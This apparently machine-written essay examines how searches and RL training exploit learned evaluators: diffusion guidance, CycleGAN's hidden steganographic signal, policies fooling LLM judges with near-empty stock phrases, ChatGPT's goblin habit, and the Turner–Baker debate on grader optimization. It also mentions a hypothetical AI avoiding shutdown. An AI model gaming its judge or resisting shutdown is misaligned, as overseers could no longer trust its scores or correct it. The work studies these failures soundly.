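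Stopping the optimizer early helps when it starts from a good image or passes through meaningful images first. Santurkar and colleagues met both conditions by starting from an image in the colours of the class and using a classifier with meaningful gradients. Fort and Whitaker's layers meet the second condition.

For guided diffusion, Kawar and colleagues measured the effect of the guidance scale with both classifiers on ImageNet. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

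| Guidance scale | Noise-trained | Also adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 / 0.37 | 0.89 / 0.39 |

With either classifier, stronger guidance makes the pictures more convincing but less varied. At a scale of 0.5, the two classifiers give nearly indistinguishable results. The main comparison ran each at its own best scale, 0.5 for the ordinary classifier and 1 for the other, so part of the difference in precision comes from the stronger guidance. Weaker guidance is not always better, as Dhariwal and Nichol found with their unlabelled model.

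The mildest form of search only selects among generated images. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated many ImageNet pictures from different random noise and kept the one with the highest classifier logit for the class. They used CLIP and DINO, another pretrained vision model, as classifiers. Every candidate came from the diffusion model, and no gradient altered it. This is much like choosing among real images in the linear example, where selection did little harm.

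As Ma and colleagues searched more, the Inception score rose but the pictures became increasingly alike, because each classifier scores each picture separately and so doesn't reward variety. They call this "verifier hacking" and blame it partly on the freedom to choose from all possible starting noise. They propose a more local search that begins with one random draw, tries several others a short distance away, moves to the best and repeats. They also combine several classifiers to avoid overfitting to one. The loss of variety may not matter to a user who wants one good picture.

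More powerful searches through a diffusion model bring back the original problem of images that fool the classifier. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) acknowledges that its samples could serve as adversarial examples against the model that scores them, and suggests training a more robust model on them. This would repeat the 2014 retraining experiment with images that are much harder to tell from photographs than CPPN patterns are.

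## The same failure when a model is trained against a learned judge

In image evolution, feature visualization and guided sampling, the weights stay fixed and the search changes a picture. Training can instead adjust a network's weights so that its outputs score higher with a judge, which is often a neural network itself. If training exploits an error in the judge, the trained network keeps producing outputs that fool the judge, even for inputs that were not in its training data.

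The usual method is reinforcement learning. The network in training, called the policy, has weights $\theta$. It receives a prompt $x$ and draws an answer $y$ at random with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the judge gives the answer a reward $R(x, y)$. Training follows the gradient of the average reward,

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x, y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

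The training program samples several answers to each prompt and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The update uses the judge's scores but not its input gradient, so this search is closer to evolution than to feature visualization, with the policy's random variation in place of mutation. Training can therefore reinforce an answer that triggers an error in the judge only if the policy sometimes produces such an answer.

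The formula treats deserved and mistaken rewards alike. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a judge that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. The average reward is then the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and training can raise it by increasing either probability. A policy that is never right but fools the judge 90% of the time gets an average reward of 0.9, while one that is right 60% of the time and never fools the judge gets 0.6. Selection favours overrated answers here for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse.

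### A map that contained a photograph

In an early case, the training did use an input gradient. CycleGAN, an image-translation method from 2017, trains two networks together. For example, $F$ turns aerial photographs into street maps and $G$ turns maps into photographs. Two more networks check that the results look like real maps and real photographs. The loss also includes $\|G(F(x)) - x\|$, which penalizes the pair for failing to recover the original photograph $x$ from its map. The designers hoped this term would make the map show what was in the photograph.

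In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) reported that the recovered photographs contained details the maps did not appear to show. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof looked solid grey on the map, yet $G$ reproduced every dot. When the researchers amplified the contrast of the generated maps, they found a faint, fine-grained signal in areas that had looked empty.

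Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the recovered photograph nearly as much as any amount of noise could, and so did saving the map as a JPEG. Smoother noise had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in fine patterns in the map that people can't see.

Training produced $F$'s hidden signal much as gradient ascent produces a fooling image. The gradient of the reconstruction error passes back through $G$ to the map, and then to the weights of $F$. Chu and colleagues also optimized the map directly, with both networks frozen. Starting from almost any map, they could find an invisible change that made $G$ output any photograph they chose. The necessary change shrank as training went on, so $G$ was becoming more sensitive to such signals. They describe $G$ as cooperating in the attack.

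This case differs from a fooled classifier in that the low reconstruction error was accurate, since the photograph really was recoverable from the map. The mistake was to assume that a low error requires a meaningful map. Many photographs correspond to the same map, differing in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so an ordinary map can't contain enough information for exact reconstruction. The loss rewarded recovering these details, which only a hidden signal could supply. The weights of $F$ came to reflect what $G$ responds to, but nothing in the experiments suggests that $F$ represented this as an error or a loophole.

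### A number written into the picture

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion to follow prompts more faithfully without paying people to rate its pictures. They treated each denoising step as an action and rewarded the finished picture. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described the picture, and a second program computed the reward by measuring how similar the description was to the prompt.

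This worked for prompts about animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes. The pictures showed the activities much more faithfully, but they also became more cartoon-like, perhaps because simple drawings are easier for LLaVA to recognize.

When a prompt specified a number of animals, the generator started to write the number into the picture. One example shows eight turtles under the lettering "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA apparently took the lettering as evidence of six turtles. The reward only compared LLaVA's description with the prompt, so no part of it counted the animals. Fort and Whitaker's search on CLIP also tended to write the caption into the image.

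Black and colleagues noticed the failure by looking at the pictures, and don't report how often it occurred. They also chose by eye which version of each model to show, taking the last one before the pictures deteriorated. There is no evidence that the generator represented LLaVA's weakness. In training, it received one score per picture, and pictures with something like the right word on them presumably scored higher. The garbled spelling fits this account, because the lettering only had to be good enough to fool LLaVA.

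### Near-empty answers marked correct

Language models now often judge the answers of other language models, because a fixed rule may reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the answer key. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary training run that used such a judge. The policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, was learning to answer questions with known answers. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a model about ten times as large. It received the question, the policy's answer and the reference answer, then output yes or no, and the policy earned a reward for each yes.

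The run collapsed, with answers shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens (pieces of words) and the policy suddenly moving far from the model it started as. When the researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, it replied with stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. A single phrase made up 94% of the replies, and the judge marked about 90% of them correct.

Zhao and colleagues tested judges on purpose only after this accident. They submitted ten responses with no content, each either a punctuation mark or an opening phrase, as answers to the questions in five test sets. The table shows the share of these that each judge wrongly accepted, on average and for the worst combination of response and test set. The last column shows how well the judge agreed with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

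| Judge | Wrongly accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Repaired judge, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people better than the smaller model from the same family did, but it was about five times as likely to accept an empty response. Accuracy on ordinary answers reveals little about such errors, because ordinary answers are almost never empty. The test set in the linear example had the same limitation.

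The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution rather than with the response they should be grading. In support of this, hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B cut its average error on a set of school arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, the error only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

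To fix the judge, they retrained it on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 fragments labelled as wrong, each the first sentence of a solution written by another model. None of the ten test responses was among these fragments. The retrained judge accepted almost no empty responses and still agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. But these error rates were measured on a fixed list of responses. In the retraining experiments on MNIST, each new classifier also learned to reject the old fooling images, and evolution then produced new ones that fooled it.

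Zhao and colleagues report no sign that the policy represented the judge's mistake, and it could have learned to produce answers that fooled the judge without doing so. Many solutions begin with a phrase of this kind, and if an answer that ended there earned a reward, training would have made such answers more common.

### Which errors training finds

If this account is right, one should be able to predict the collapse from how often the policy produces an empty answer and how often the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with 14 kinds of answer that contain no solution. They multiply the two rates and call the product, times the number of answers per training step, the exposure:

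$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{policy produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

Suppose each training step has 256 answers. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 6.1 rewards per step. A second pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that appears in only 0.3% of answers, earns about 0.7. The first pattern should become the more common one as training continues, even though the judge is worse at detecting the second.

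In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy came to exploit an error of the judge. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Neither measure uses information about what the policy represents, and exposure predicted the first pattern so well that an intention to fool the judge would add little to the explanation.

The experiment was somewhat artificial because Lyu and colleagues added such patterns to the small policy's earlier training data. The policy almost never produced them by itself, and without the added examples no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Some newer judges also resist nearly all the patterns. One from 2026 accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

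Exploitation appeared only on hard problems. The training method weights each answer by subtracting the mean reward for all answers in the group sampled from the same prompt, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. An empty answer that the judge accepts therefore gets the most weight on problems where the policy rarely finds a correct answer. The hard and easy problems in this experiment also came from different sources, which may also explain part of the difference.

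Errors that the policy cannot trigger do much less harm than errors it can. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic rewards. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the flips. In another, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, from 85.6% with a correct checker.

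Collapse into empty text is only one possible outcome. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a policy against a judge that had no reference answers, and didn't plant any errors. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share of correct answers didn't change significantly. The other two runs showed no inflation. A second judge, from a different model family, also accepted more of the wrong answers from the inflated runs it checked. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the answers that exploited the judge were ordinary wrong solutions to arithmetic problems, which a reader would recognize as attempts.

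Training against an imperfect judge sometimes works. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy trained against a language-model judge while an exact checker also scored every answer. The judge's score reached 1.00, which was too high, but the exact score also rose, from 0.73 to 0.87. The paper concludes that training exploits a judge's inflated scores only for behaviour that the policy can reach.

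### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case of 2026 comes from ChatGPT, which offered users a choice of personalities. One of these, "Nerdy", was supposed to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, and OpenAI trained it by rewarding answers in that style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that this reward unintentionally favoured metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The article doesn't describe how the company computed the reward, but scoring a playful style presumably takes a model.

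The first clear sign came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include it in the check. They found that its use had risen by 175% since the model's launch. After a further rise with GPT-5.4, a second analysis found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

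OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward scored the answers with creature words higher. This failure is much milder than marking empty answers correct, and closer to the evolved baseball with its many stitches. A goblin can be part of playful writing, as stitches are part of a baseball, but in both cases optimization repeated the feature far too often.

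The habit also spread to answers that this reward never scored. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes this partly to a feedback loop in which answers from one round of training became examples for the next. The spread is weak evidence against the idea that the model represented the judge's preference and catered to it, because such a model would have had reason to mention goblins only where they earned a reward. OpenAI's explanation involves only small incentives and their side effects.

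In March 2026 the company retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too. The company has added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, for the model to hold back.

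## Whether the absence of adversarial intent protects an agent

OpenAI did not want goblins, and there is no sign that its model was trying to exploit the reward. Most of the image searches had no hostile purpose either. This suggests an argument about agents, meaning AI systems that consider possible plans and carry out one that they rate highly:

1. In the image cases, neither the people nor the search aimed at errors.
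2. The results were errors all the same.
3. So a search can end at an input that fools its evaluator without any adversarial intent.
4. An agent that picks plans by a learned evaluator's score runs a search of the same kind.
5. So the agent's good intentions do not protect it from fooling its own evaluator.

If the argument is sound, an agent that is sincerely trying to cure a disease may choose a plan that its evaluation model wrongly rates as a cure.

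### What the image cases establish

Whether the first step is true depends on what "intent" means. If it means the purpose of the people using the optimizer, the step holds for feature visualization and classifier guidance, whose users want a clear picture. It is less certain for the evolved images, but this hardly matters because image evolution produced almost the same confidences when Gupta and colleagues used it as a deliberate attack.

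If intent is a property of the objective, a search that maximized the score for one class had no adversarial intent. The search for an image that would outscore ten famous paintings on their own titles did have it, because almost any success would be a classifier error.

Intent can also mean representing the evaluator's mistakes and aiming at them. None of the searches did this, so the argument's first step holds for all of them, but it holds because they had no intentions at all. Gradient ascent has no basis for preferring a real starfish to a pattern with the same score. This weakens the argument, because its conclusion is about an agent with good intentions, and an agent that wants a real starfish might behave differently.

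The second step is true only with the word "often", because the search that produced the fooling images also produced a recognizable chain-link fence, and stronger guidance sometimes made diffusion pictures better. But one clear case is enough for the third step, which only denies that intent is necessary. Intent may still make a difference, just as drunk drivers have more accidents even though a sober driver can skid off an icy road. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step, that an agent's planning resembles these searches closely enough.

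### Evaluation-child and value-child

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Baker (2022) accept that some agents would search this way and argue that nobody should build them. Turner published the essay as TurnTrout on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work.

The essay describes a system with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that rates them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. An actor that wants only a high grade is looking for

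$$p^* = \arg\max_p \mathrm{Grader}(p)$$

where $p$ ranges over all possible plans. This is the formula for the image searches with plans in place of pictures. A plan that makes many diamonds could have a high grade, and so could a plan that makes none but causes the grader to overestimate. Plans are also numerous. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps there are $10^{20}$ of them, and the number grows tenfold with every further step.

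Turner and Baker call this design grader optimization. The actor need not tamper with the grader, which may just be a calculation inside the agent. Their objection does not apply to using a grader to give rewards during training, because a reward can shape an agent's behavior without becoming its goal. So the language model that learned to satisfy its judge with stock phrases is not necessarily an example of grader optimization.

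They illustrate the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, he becomes "evaluation-child", who wants to do whatever she would *rate* as working hard and behaving well. In the other, he becomes "value-child", who wants to work hard and behave well.

At first the two children behave alike. But evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and as he grows smarter he learns the model's quirks. His mother has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans higher if they involve the teacher, so he spends more time near the gym. Eventually he discovers that writing strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head by 63 degrees makes the model return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to write the symbols, because writing them isn't hard work.

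Evaluation-child has adversarial intent even in the strictest sense, because he studies his mother's errors and tries to exploit them. The image searches had no such intent, but they still found images that fooled the classifier, much as the blackboard symbols fool his mother. One search changed single pixels at random, with no model of AlexNet, and produced scattered dots that fooled it. An agent can therefore exploit an evaluator's errors without intending to.

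Turner and Baker have a reply, which Charles Foster's comment on their essay states most clearly. An agent that rates every possible plan asks what would happen if it carried out plan X, but not what would happen if it generated plans by method Y. If it asked the second question, it could foresee that choosing the top-rated of all possible plans would lead to one that fools its evaluator, and it would drop that method because it wants real diamonds. On this view, good intentions protect an agent if it can reason about its own planning. Gradient ascent cannot, so the image cases are not evidence against this reply.

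Turner concedes that value-child can still be fooled. One commenter imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen and that value-child would really be overestimating the plan. He claims only that value-child does not look for such mistakes on purpose. But the image searches did not look for them on purpose either, so the lack of intent alone cannot protect him.

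### A planner that climbs a score

Turner later sketched a program to show how an agent with real values might plan. The program starts with an empty plan and samples five possible changes. It predicts the consequences of each and accepts the first that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement.

This is the same loop as the single-pixel search, except that it samples changes five at a time. Both try changes and keep one if it raises the score. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why the program did not count as grader optimization, since its only apparent purpose was to raise the output of the part that counts diamonds. Turner tried several definitions of the difference and admitted that none was sufficient.

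Turner answered that the part of the agent that proposes changes has learned from past successes at making diamonds, so it will suggest visiting a mine or improving a manufacturing process. It has never been rewarded for suggesting a plan that only impresses the evaluator. An agent that had learned to seek high evaluations would propose different plans, such as studying the evaluator's code.

In image evolution, the encoding affects which images a search finds. Searches over the input of BigGAN, for example, don't end in static. But in *FuseDream*, the score for "cat" rose while the picture still showed a dog. By analogy, an agent that considers only sensible plans can still choose one that does the wrong thing.

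One commenter on the essay suggested that the brain plans somewhat like classifier guidance makes pictures. It would have a model of plausible plans and adjust them using a signal for whether they would achieve the aim. Such a model should rule out incoherent plans, the equivalent of static in a picture. It would not necessarily rule out plans that the signal overrates, since CLIP-guided pictures scored higher than people's judgments warranted.

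Turner also points out that people do not compare all possible plans, and reports rarely considering more than three at a time. Comparing fewer plans reduces the problem because it weakens the optimizer's curse. But this protection comes from searching less, so an agent with bad intentions would make the same smaller errors if it considered only three plans.

Shah replied that considering only a few plans does not by itself make an agent safe, because a capable agent's two or three plans are not random, and one has to ask how it came up with them. For example, once trained, the language model that learned to reply with stock phrases fooled its judge without comparing alternatives, because training had already searched for high-scoring replies. An agent whose habits formed under a flawed evaluator could likewise fool that evaluator with the first plan it proposes, without wanting to fool anyone.

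### Honest mistakes and wrong values

Among other objections to Turner and Baker's essay, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on LessWrong, argued that closing off part of the space of plans still leaves a search through the rest, and that people already plan the way Turner recommends and still join cults and invent crazy ideologies. Turner answered that in most such cases somebody else had optimized the ideas to win converts, so there was an adversary. Wei Dai replied that many strange religions and philosophies come from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves.

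A person who searches honestly, but judges ideas by how convincing they seem, can arrive at one that seems far more convincing than it should. This is probably the closest human counterpart to a fooling image. Turner accepted that such ideas may be more common than the essay assumed, but maintained that grader optimization would still be much worse.

Wei Dai also argued that the amount of search matters. To match human society's achievements, an AI may have to search through as many ideas as society does. Suppose, for illustration, that one idea in a million is dangerously convincing. A planner that considers 10,000 ideas has about a 1% chance of encountering one, while one that considers ten million would encounter ten on average.

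A planner could protect itself by considering fewer ideas, but Wei Dai expects an AI that searches less to lose to one that searches more. Turner thinks this is backwards, because an agent that rates every plan has to spend effort defending its evaluator against inputs that its own search finds. The image results support each view in different cases. Without constraints, more optimization raised the scores but did not improve the pictures. In guided diffusion, a tenfold increase in the guidance scale made the pictures much better. More search therefore helps only while the evaluator remains accurate for the candidates that the search reaches.

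Shah's main objection was that the parable compares a flawed evaluator with perfect values, when whoever instils the values can make mistakes too. A mother might accidentally raise a child who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Or the trainers of a diamond-making AI might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for it, and it might come to value pictures. The designers would then get a plan that scores well by the agent's values and badly by their own, even though the agent was not fooling itself.

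Turner replied that values need not be perfect. Someone who cares slightly more about grades than learning and someone with the opposite preference can both do well at school. This is plausible for small differences, but it does not help in Shah's examples, where the agent values the wrong thing and pursues it competently.

Another of Shah's examples bears more directly on the fourth step. An AI that really wants diamonds finds a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves some impurities, and it isn't sure whether the result still counts as diamond. It runs so many factories that even a 0.001% saving is large, so it has reason to keep examining such borderline cases. If its concept of a diamond is too broad anywhere, its search for savings will tend to lead it to a product that it wrongly accepts as diamond, even though it has no wish to deceive anyone, including itself.

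A defender of Turner's view answered that the AI would notice the ambiguity and look for efficiencies that avoid it, because it does not want a universe of things that aren't diamonds. This would help if the AI could tell when its judgment had become unreliable, but the image classifiers could not. Many of them classified images of static with 99% confidence, so their output contained no warning.

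### Searches that nobody should run

Turner also objects that grader optimization sets two parts of one system against each other, since the actor tries to trick the grader and the grader tries not to be tricked. This objection applies an older design rule from Arbital, an online wiki about AI alignment. Under its *Non-adversarial principle*, a design should never bring an advanced AI into conflict with its operators.

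If an AI is not ready to use the internet, the principle recommends asking first how to build it so that it would not try to, and only then how to block its connection. Blocking is still a sensible fallback, like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, but the plan should not depend on it. If the AI does search for a way out, its designers must hope they have thought of everything the search could find. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017), Yudkowsky asks of every proposed safeguard how designers can avoid setting the programmers and the agent against each other.

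The image cases show why the principle is hard to apply. Inspecting the 2014 evolution program would not reveal a computation aimed at fooling the classifier. The program searches for images with high scores, and some of those are fooling images. Arbital acknowledges a similar difficulty, that searches we want often contain smaller searches we don't want. For example, a sufficiently smart search for ways to fetch coffee would include a search for ways to avoid being switched off, because a machine that is off cannot fetch coffee. Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

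Adversarial training is one of the more successful remedies for meaningless gradients, though it seems to violate the principle by deliberately searching for the network's errors. It can be reconciled with the principle because the designers limit how far the attack may change each photograph and use every error it finds to correct the network. The search stops when training ends, and the finished system does not depend on the network withstanding it.

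Retraining on fooling images is closer to the kind of design Arbital warns against when it compares a badly designed AI to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the bread. In the MNIST experiment, evolution could still fool the fifteenth network. There is a similar problem with using many graders and choosing plans that all of them rate highly, which was suggested in the discussion of the essay. Turner answered that the actor would still be working against the graders. In the image experiments, requiring high confidence from three networks made the search harder, but evolution still succeeded for many classes.

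### Goodhart effects with and without an opponent

Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it, covers several different failures. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified them in 2018, and two of their categories are relevant here. In an *extremal* effect, optimization pushes the measure into a range where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. In an *adversarial* effect, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure.

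The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels shows a clear extremal effect, even though no opponent is involved. Its score reliably indicates the class of real images, but not of the input that maximizes the score.

In a comment on Turner and Baker's essay, Manheim called grader optimization an adversarial effect. That description fits evaluation-child, who has a different goal from his mother's and understands how she rates him. It fits gradient ascent less well. If seeking only a high score made a search an adversary, every optimizer would be one, and there would be no distinction between adversaries and other optimizers.

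The classification shows what the five-step argument can support. The image cases are evidence that extremal effects occur without an opponent. They are also a reason to expect these effects if an agent's planning takes it far enough from familiar situations. But they are not evidence that the agent will begin to study and exploit its evaluator as evaluation-child does.

Value-child has no goal that conflicts with working hard, so he avoids the adversarial effect, but not necessarily the extremal one. If he looks for the plan he predicts will lead to the *most* hard work, he may reach options he has no experience with, such as brain surgery by a friend, where his predictions are poor.

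### What an attacker adds

Many proposals for training a safe AI use a second model, a helper, to train or check the main one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, distinguishes the main system's ability to exploit errors in the helper from its incentive to do so. Both contribute to the risk. The table gives the report's ratings, which are subjective.

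| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people judge other AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, extended by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

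"Incentive" here mostly describes the training objective. It is high when training optimizes the helper's output, and it does not require a wish to deceive. According to the FAR.AI report, the "adversary" may be just stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights.

The fourth method is the closest to value-child. A model breaks a hard question into parts and passes them to copies of itself, and it has an incentive to avoid questions that would confuse them. The report describes this as a real advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. But the model also has unusually good information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread through the whole tree of questions. The "medium" rating is a judgment, but it implies that a low incentive reduces the risk without removing it.

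An agent that plans with its own evaluator also has better access to it than many attackers do, even when the agent has no intent to fool the evaluator. The agent can query it as often as computing power allows, and perhaps use its gradient. An outside attacker may know only roughly how the system works, or may have to send it one input at a time.

An attacker still has advantages that a search without adversarial intent lacks, including concealment. The 2013 search for adversarial examples penalized large changes, so the altered photographs looked like the originals. A search that only raises a score has no such penalty, and people can see at a glance that the static it produces is not a starfish. But concealment can also arise without an attacker if the objective rewards a normal appearance, as it did for CycleGAN's maps. An agent whose evaluator penalizes suspicious-looking plans might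 similarly end up with a bad plan that looks ordinary.

An attacker also chooses which error to cause. Someone who wants to get past a face-recognition gate needs the system to accept a particular person. A search with no such goal ends at whatever overrated input is easiest to reach. When an agent searches over plans, most errors would therefore probably be failures, such as a factory that produces no diamonds, rather than harm aimed at anyone. A failed plan can still do great damage if it uses a lot of resources or cannot be reversed.

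Attackers also adapt to defences. A search with no intent to attack does too when someone reruns it, as the fifteen MNIST networks showed, but only within the limits of its program. Evolution kept using CPPNs against the retrained ImageNet network, even though that network had partly learned to detect the images they produce. An attacker would have tried another kind of image, such as static.

Deliberate attacks also find errors that ordinary optimization misses. The FAR.AI report describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which trained it to resist an opponent but left weaknesses that a targeted search could find. Researchers trained another program specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and this program won 97% of games against a superhuman version. The attack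 still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play.

A search with intent in this sense, meaning an objective that rewards the evaluator's errors, therefore finds many more errors than a search without it. Leaving out that reward is worthwhile, but it does not make an agent safe.

### Checking a result against what was wanted

The researchers could look at the pictures to check whether they matched what people wanted, but none of the image searches could make that check.

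An agent could have such a source too. It could check a plan with a model that played no part in the search, or try the plan on a small scale. A diamond-making AI could produce one stone and test its hardness before building a factory. The result would depend on the stone rather than on the estimate that made the plan attractive. The ability to make such checks is the most important difference between an agent and the image searches, but the image experiments provide no evidence about how much the checks would help.

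How well a check protects an agent would depend on how the agent uses it. Suppose a check accepts every good plan and rejects 95% of overrated ones. If a search produces 10 good plans and 90 overrated ones, all 10 good plans pass, along with an average of 4.5 overrated ones. Overrated plans fall from 90% of the candidates to about 31% of those accepted.

Now suppose that the search produces only overrated plans, as gradient ascent without constraints mostly produces fooling images. The check rejects 19 out of 20. An agent that keeps trying will accept a plan after 20 attempts on average, and that plan will always be bad, so the check only delays the error. If the agent also adjusts each new plan to get closer to passing, the check becomes part of the score, and the search can start to exploit the check's errors as well.

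An agent that wants real diamonds can also treat a long run of rejections as evidence that its way of searching is unreliable, and stop. Wei Dai raised a similar possibility in the discussion with Turner. Turner and Baker had imagined a team of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years evaluating a plan, and argued that some plan would manipulate them into giving it an enormous rating. Wei Dai answered that a careful evaluator would spend the first 4,999 years improving its own judgment without looking at the plan, and would return an error instead of a rating if it still wasn't sure it could evaluate the plan safely.

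Turner replied that the evaluator would still be open to manipulation unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust. That is true of any procedure that has to rate every plan, but declining to rate a plan is easier than rating it correctly. The image classifiers could not decline, because standard classifiers have no output for "none of these". An agent can decline only if its designers give it a way to, and it will decline at the right time only if it can recognize when it cannot judge a plan.

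## The dispute over the most face-like image

An agent that rates every possible plan and picks the highest-rated one runs the same kind of search as the image programs. But a learned model can generate outputs without maximizing anything, and a planner might work that way too. A 2022 dispute about whether AI can learn human values centered on this possibility, and both sides used pictures of faces as their example.

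### Noses and boredom

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) collects objections to the argument that superhuman AI would probably be a catastrophe. That argument relies partly on Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. In his example, an AI that has learned everything people value except avoiding boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one excellent moment.

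Grace answered that faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose no longer looks human. But systems that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. Grace showed eight unselected faces from This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated portraits, and wrote that almost none of the site's faces are visibly deformed, although one had come out as neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. Learning from many examples tends to produce smaller errors, and Grace saw no reason to think that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous.

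Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied on Twitter, and his colleague Rob Bensinger copied the reply into the online discussion of the essay. On this point Soares wrote, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that AI can learn what a face is, but that if you ask it for the "faciest possible thing", the result doesn't look much like a human face. He added that this was one of many objections. Another was whether anyone could aim an AI at a human concept even after it had learned it.

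Charles Foster objected that "faciest possible" is ambiguous. It could mean the picture to which a generator assigns the highest probability. Foster posted one from the generator StyleGAN2 and described it as a perfectly normal face. The phrase could also mean the picture that maximizes a classifier's score for "face". Foster thought Soares probably meant this, but asked why it mattered, since nobody uses face generators that way.

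### Three operations on the same faces

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of picture $x$ among pictures of faces, and $f(x)$ a classifier's score for "face". A generator draws a sample from $p$, so common kinds of face appear more often than rare ones. The most probable picture is $\arg\max_x p(x)$, while the highest-scoring picture is $\arg\max_x f(x)$, which does not involve $p(x)$.

A small made-up example shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose that we describe a picture only by which of 20 details it contains, such as glasses, a beard, freckles or earrings. Each detail appears in 10% of faces and in 0.1% of other pictures, independently of the rest, and half of all pictures are faces. A classifier that knows these numbers can compute the exact log odds that a picture with $k$ details is a face:

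$$f(x) = k \ln\frac{0.1}{0.001} + (20 - k) \ln\frac{0.9}{0.999} \approx 4.61\,k - 0.104\,(20 - k)$$

| Operation | Details | Probability of that exact picture among faces | Score | Confidence in "face" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a sample (typical result) | 2 | 0.15% | 7.3 | 99.9% |
| Find the most probable picture | 0 | 12.2% | −2.1 | 11% |
| Find the highest score | 20 | $10^{-20}$ | 92.1 | almost 100% |

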